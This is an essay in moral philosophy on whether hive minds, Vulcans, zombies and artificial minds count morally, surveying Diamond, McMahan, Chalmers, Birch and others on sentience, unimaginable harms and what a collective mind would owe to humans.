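Mara's collective can ask its members what they feel, but it feels nothing when a stranger outside the link burns her hand. Because it cannot imagine her pain, it might conclude that her pain doesn't matter. Humans often reason this way about fish and insects.

This reasoning treats a limit of the observer as a fact about the sufferer. Suppose two people watch the stranger burn her hand, and one of them was born unable to feel pain. If the stranger's pain mattered only when an observer could imagine it, it would matter when one of them watched but not when the other did. If the person who can't feel pain got better at imagining it, the stranger's pain would start to matter whichever of them watched, although the burn had not changed. The same rule would have excused the hive queen from caring about humans.

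Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there only if one would probably have found it if it were. This weakens a more careful version of the argument, which treats the failure to empathise as evidence that there is nothing to empathise with. Most people would struggle to empathise with a lamprey whether or not lampreys suffer, so their failure is very weak evidence that lampreys don't suffer.

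### Concern that depends on a shared life

The philosopher Cora Diamond gives a much better reason to connect moral concern with what we share. Peter Singer and Tom Regan had argued that any being that can suffer has interests, and that we should give its interests the same consideration as our own. Diamond (1978), herself a vegetarian, objects to this argument in *Eating Meat and Eating People*. She points out that we don't eat our dead, even when they died in car accidents and nobody would have to kill or hurt them. A list of capacities also can't explain why we hold a funeral for a two-day-old baby but not for a puppy. We learn what a human being is partly by naming people, burying them and sitting with them at meals. On her view, duties to people are part of our idea of a human being, not something we work out from what humans can do or feel.

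Diamond therefore denies that something's capacity to suffer is enough, by itself, to show that we ought not to make it suffer. She thinks it must already have some place in our lives. Animals can have such a place as "fellow creatures", by which she means beings who live and die as we do and whose company we might seek, not a biological category. Her example comes from George Orwell, who could not bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier in Spain because the man was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell already knew that soldiers could suffer, but he didn't shoot because he saw this man as a fellow creature.

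Diamond admits that her approach cannot persuade someone who has no such response to other creatures, and she thinks that reasons meant to convince anyone, "Martian or human being", are far less compelling than they seem. So if a collective had never lived with humans, perhaps no list of human capacities would persuade it that human pain matters.

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, replies to such views by distinguishing two kinds of moral reason. A mother has a reason to help her child that strangers don't share, but everyone has a reason not to hurt the child, because she can be hurt. McMahan considers humans with cognitive disabilities so severe that their mental capacities are no greater than those of some animals. If they matter more than those animals only because they are related to other humans, Martians would owe them no more than they owe the animals, apart from the kind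 of special treatment we owe other people's pets. One can extend the point to everybody. If human suffering mattered only within a shared human life, Martians would have no reason of their own to avoid hurting any of us.

McMahan makes another objection to Stephen Mulhall, whose view resembles Diamond's. If our practices gave disabled people their moral status, he argues, then those whom earlier generations shut away in dismal institutions mattered less at the time than they would now.

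Diamond has a partial answer to this. She says that a hard-headed slaveholder might think his neighbour foolish, but not mad, for freeing his slaves on his deathbed. He would think the neighbour mad if he had freed his cows. The slaveholder knows at some level that slaves are people, so we can criticise him by appealing to what he already recognises. *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (2008) also draws on her paper to argue that being human matters in moral thinking. But the appeal she makes to the slaveholder does not help with a collective that has never recognised a human as anything in particular.

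Diamond treats our fellowship with animals as an extension of our idea of human life. McMahan asks why it couldn't come instead from noticing what we share with every being that has a life to lead and can suffer. People who have never met an octopus sometimes come to care about octopuses after reading about experiments on them. Diamond may well be right about how concern usually starts, and her account fits the albino rats, which freed only rats from strains they had lived with. But it would be strange if an animal's suffering began to matter only once someone had lived with the animal.

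### What a being needs in order to count

If moral status depends on what a being is like, we need to know which features matter. Sentientism is the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is conscious or, in a narrower version, if and only if it can feel good or bad. The narrower version goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Its appeal is that a burn is bad because of how it feels, so we need no further theory to explain why it matters.

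Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, considers the narrower version almost obviously false because of what it implies about Vulcans. He thinks it would be monstrous for a driver to kill the Vulcan from the hospital ward to save an hour, even if nobody else would be worse off. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human, because their lives matter about as much as ours. But he would let five zombies die to save one human, since zombies have no experiences.

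Chalmers supports this judgement by imagining people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling should matter so much. If they matter much less, real people with a narrow emotional range also matter less than others, which he finds monstrous. But a similar argument can be made against his own view. If consciousness can fade by small steps, a barely conscious being differs only slightly from a zombie, yet Chalmers is inclined to think that only the conscious one matters. He would have to deny that consciousness can fade this way, or accept that a small difference can decide whether a being counts.

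David DeGrazia takes the opposite view of a similar case, which Shepherd describes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*. DeGrazia imagines angels who are conscious and aim to do what is right, but don't feel good when they succeed or bad when they fail. He thinks they have nothing at stake. Shepherd finds both this view and Chalmers's judgement about Vulcans somewhat compelling.

A Vulcan has more at stake if it can really want things. Chalmers notes that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other. Declan Smithies, who defends the narrower version, replies with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on radios for no further purpose. Smithies thinks that without feelings we would have no better reason to act than Radioman has. But the Vulcan on the ward isn't much like Radioman, because it judges that relieving pain is important and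 acts on that judgement.

If Vulcans count, perhaps every conscious being does. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is occasional brightness, and he thinks it clearly has no moral status. Chalmers is less sure, because he is attracted to a view on which any kind of consciousness gives a being some moral status and conscious thought gives it full moral status.

*Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (van der Deijl, 2025) gives another argument for including all conscious beings. Constanze, an imagined patient, is conscious, but her illness keeps her in a state that is neither good nor bad for her overall. If we could easily cure her and didn't, we would wrong her, so she must still count. Van der Deijl concludes that consciousness matters because it gives a being a *level* of well-being, which can be zero. A lake at zero degrees likewise has a temperature, while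 the number seven has none. This view seems to include the blob too, though it is hard to see what anyone could do to benefit it.

Luke Roelofs defends a middle view, on which what matters is consciousness that presents its subject with reasons for action. The argument, which Shepherd quotes, is roughly this:

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
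3. The kind of motivation involved in having interests requires consciousness.

So a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. This criterion includes the Vulcan and excludes the blob. Chalmers worries that it also excludes "pure thinkers", imagined beings that think consciously about mathematics or philosophy but have no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He believes killing one would be a very serious wrong. But he acknowledges that such a being may at least want to think, in which case Roelofs can include it.

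Shepherd doubts the third premise, because a zombie could have the same plans and values as a conscious being. Roelofs replies that empathy with a zombie is always mistaken, since zombies claim to feel things that they don't. Shepherd then imagines a zombie version of a Vulcan, which makes no such claims and asks us only to respect its goals. He sees no good reason to respect the Vulcan's goals and ignore the zombie's. Birch has suggested that the Vulcan differs because it *experiences* the success or failure of its projects, but Shepherd asks why that should matter if the experience feels neither good nor bad. Delon, in *Agential value*, also argues that things can go well or badly for a being that isn't sentient.

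Shelly Kagan's example makes this view more tempting. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother, also a robot, begs her to stop. Kagan has no doubt that the scientist would be doing wrong, even though neither robot is sentient. Uriah Kriegel fairly objects that words such as "desperately" encourage readers to imagine feelings that the robots don't have. If the mother calmly said that she had plans for her child and would feel nothing if they failed, many readers would care much less. But a Vulcan mother would say the same, so these readers may also doubt that the Vulcan matters.

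The table shows what each view implies.

| What a being needs | Octopus in pain | Vulcan | Blob that experiences light | Collective with plans but no experiences | Member who feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity to feel good or bad | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Consciousness that can motivate | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
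| Any consciousness | Counts | Counts | Counts, at least partly | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Consciousness or sophisticated agency | Counts | Counts | Doubtful | May count | Counts |

Anything that suffers counts on all four views, whether it is an animal, a collective or a member of a collective. The views differ only about beings that don't suffer, so the choice between them makes little difference to most animals. Chalmers thinks feeling is among the oldest kinds of consciousness in evolution, and that an animal that is conscious at all can probably feel pain. He expects the choice to matter more for artificial minds, which might think or perceive consciously before they can feel good or bad.

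A collective that thinks consciously but never feels anything is in the same position as the Vulcan. If agency without consciousness is enough to count morally, the drug company may count too, and closing it down could wrong the company itself as well as its employees. Few people would accept this, which is some reason to doubt that agency is enough.

### Harms that humans cannot imagine

Even if all suffering counts, we may not recognise some of it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, use "alien harms" to mean harms that we can neither undergo nor imagine undergoing. Their example is Emma, a hypothetical computer emulation of a human brain, based on scans of thousands of people. To make her safe and useful, a company erases her memories, deceives her, and makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has thoughts it doesn't want. Bradley and Saad identify ten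 ways in which this could wrong her, then argue that the company would also have to rule out harms that nobody has thought of. Much of her training puts her in states well outside the normal human range, and brain science might not reveal whether she suffers in them.

Bradley and Saad count anything that damages a being's interests as a harm, so an alien harm need not involve suffering. Splitting a collective in two might harm it without making it suffer. Other alien harms might feel terrible in ways humans have no words for. Human loneliness might be an alien harm to a collective that has never been alone.

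We can give weight to a harm even if we can't imagine it. Researchers could test what a being will give up to avoid a state, as they did with hermit crabs and electric shocks. If the being can talk, they could ask how intense the state is and whether it crowds out everything else. Lee thinks any intelligent conscious being could understand structural facts like these. Researchers could also let the being refuse. But Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, not the suffering itself. If they have trained her not to complain, we can learn almost nothing from her silence.

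The mere possibility of an alien harm gives us little reason to avoid a treatment, because the treatment might equally bring an alien benefit. Bradley and Saad mention alien benefits but set them aside. To give an alien harm weight, we need some reason to think the treatment is more likely to hurt the being than to help it, such as the being's attempts to escape.

The reason doesn't have to be conclusive. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's would require her makers to justify what they do. One stage of her training lasts about 10 million years for her. If she suffered in only one year out of every thousand, a 1 per cent chance would still give an expected total of 100 years of suffering. In calculations like this, a large enough imagined harm outweighs any small probability. Bradley and Saad reply that one can demand a justification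 without letting such calculations decide everything. They note that we don't let airlines or drinks companies impose anything like a 1 per cent risk of serious harm on people.

### One harm or many

If Mara and her collective each feel a separate pain when she burns her hand, there are two harms, even if the pains feel exactly alike. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, in a universe so large that every possible pain already occurs somewhere, hurting someone would never add to the amount of suffering.

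If Mara and the collective share a single pain, as Roelofs thinks they might, it is less clear how to count it. We could count it once for every subject who feels it. But a collective of 1,000 people contains 2⁹⁹⁹ groups that include Mara, counting Mara alone and the whole collective. If every one of these groups were a subject that shared the pain of her burn, we would have to count that pain more than 10³⁰⁰ times, and it would outweigh any ordinary person's suffering. It seems better to count the pain once, just as we don't add the weight of a person's brain to the weight of the person.

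The pain's further effects can still be separate harms. The burn might keep Mara awake all night while the collective, which has 999 other members, hardly notices it. The collective also has an interest in surviving that may not depend on pain. If engineers permanently ended the link, they might kill a conscious being even if none of the 1,000 members were hurt.

It may be impossible to find out whether there is one pain or two. This doesn't matter if the only question is whether to treat Mara's hand. But suppose there is only one dose of painkiller, and a stranger has a burn one and a half times as painful as Mara's. If Mara and the collective have two equally bad pains, giving her the dose relieves more suffering. If they share one, the stranger should get it.

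The separateness of persons also applies between a whole and its members when they suffer separately. An anthead's enjoyment of a play doesn't make up for the agony of an insect inside it unless the insect shares the enjoyment.

### Precautions for uncertain cases

People have to decide how to treat crabs before all these questions are settled. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch proposes a precautionary approach. He calls a being a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, which it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. He argues that people whose decisions could make a sentience candidate suffer should consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk. He wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to help judge this. If the evidence about a being falls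 short but research could improve it, he recommends prioritizing that research.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews has criticised testing species one at a time against lists of markers. She argued in 2024 that scientists should assume all animals are conscious and investigate *how* they are conscious. Neglected species would then not lose out because few people had studied them. However, the assumption doesn't cover collectives or machines, and we would still need to know what hurts an animal to decide how to treat it.

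Others would use a probability as the threshold. Bradley and Saad cite Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who would extend moral consideration to an AI system with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious. Birch's second condition seems too strict by that standard, because a being could easily pass the threshold while nobody had any idea what hurt it. A being that suffers only alien harms might be in this position.

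Birch could reply that nobody knows how to calculate such a probability for a strange mind, and that we can't design precautions against a harm we can't identify. The second point is true of specific precautions, such as stunning a crab before boiling it. But we don't need to know what hurts a being to leave it alone or, if it is artificial, to choose not to make it.

### What a strange mind owes to humans

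A collective mind that met humans would face the same questions about us. If it weren't a moral agent, it would owe us nothing, just as a flood owes nothing to the people it drowns. Some philosophers think moral agency requires feelings, but suppose the collective is a moral agent.

On McMahan's account, our capacity to suffer gives any moral agent a reason not to hurt us, whether or not it shares our feelings or our way of life. The collective's limitations may still reduce its other duties to us. If it can't understand loneliness, it may be unable to offer much comfort to a lonely person, and nobody is obliged to do what they can't. But it doesn't need empathy to stop doing something when people scream and beg it to stop. Its duty not to hurt us is the same as a human's, but it should take more care because it has more reason to distrust its guesses about us, just as drivers must go more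 slowly in fog to avoid hitting anyone.

Suppose the collective floods a valley to make a reservoir and badly injures thousands of people, without realising that humans can suffer. Derek Parfit distinguished between what is wrong given the facts and what is wrong given the evidence. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient dies of an undetectable allergy, she did the wrong thing given the facts but the right thing given her evidence. Likewise, if the collective couldn't have known that humans suffer, flooding the valley was wrong only given the facts, and the collective isn't to blame. The people in the valley still counted just as much as if it had known.

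The collective's excuse is weaker if it could have found out that people suffer. In 1983 Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he hasn't read the medical journal that would have warned him. He is at least to blame for not keeping up with his field, though philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the injury. If the collective had spent years watching people run from fires and bandage their burns, it should have investigated before flooding the valley. Humans would easily qualify as sentience candidates by Birch's standard.

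A very different mind may have an excuse that humans usually lack for overlooking suffering. If a collective mind has only ever known bodies that were part of a larger mind, it may never have occurred to it that a single body could suffer on its own, and it can hardly be blamed for not checking. The surgeons who once operated on babies with little or no anaesthetic had no such excuse, because they knew that people can suffer and could hear babies cry. Some of them, however, limited anaesthetics because they could be dangerous for newborns.

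The collective might instead know that floods cause humans terrible pain but not see why that matters. Philosophers disagree about whether such moral ignorance is an excuse. Gideon Rosen argues that it can be, if the person isn't to blame for having false moral beliefs. Elizabeth Harman argues that it usually isn't, because someone who harms others out of a false moral belief still doesn't care about them enough. Rosen's view is easier to accept when applied to a collective that, like the Vulcan, has never felt bad than when applied to a human, who has learned from experience why pain matters.

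Any excuse the collective had would end once the survivors explained what the flood did to them and why it mattered. It would then have to stop the flooding and help the people it had injured, just as a driver who hits a cyclist through no fault of her own must still stop and call an ambulance. It should first ask the survivors what would help, since it might not know.
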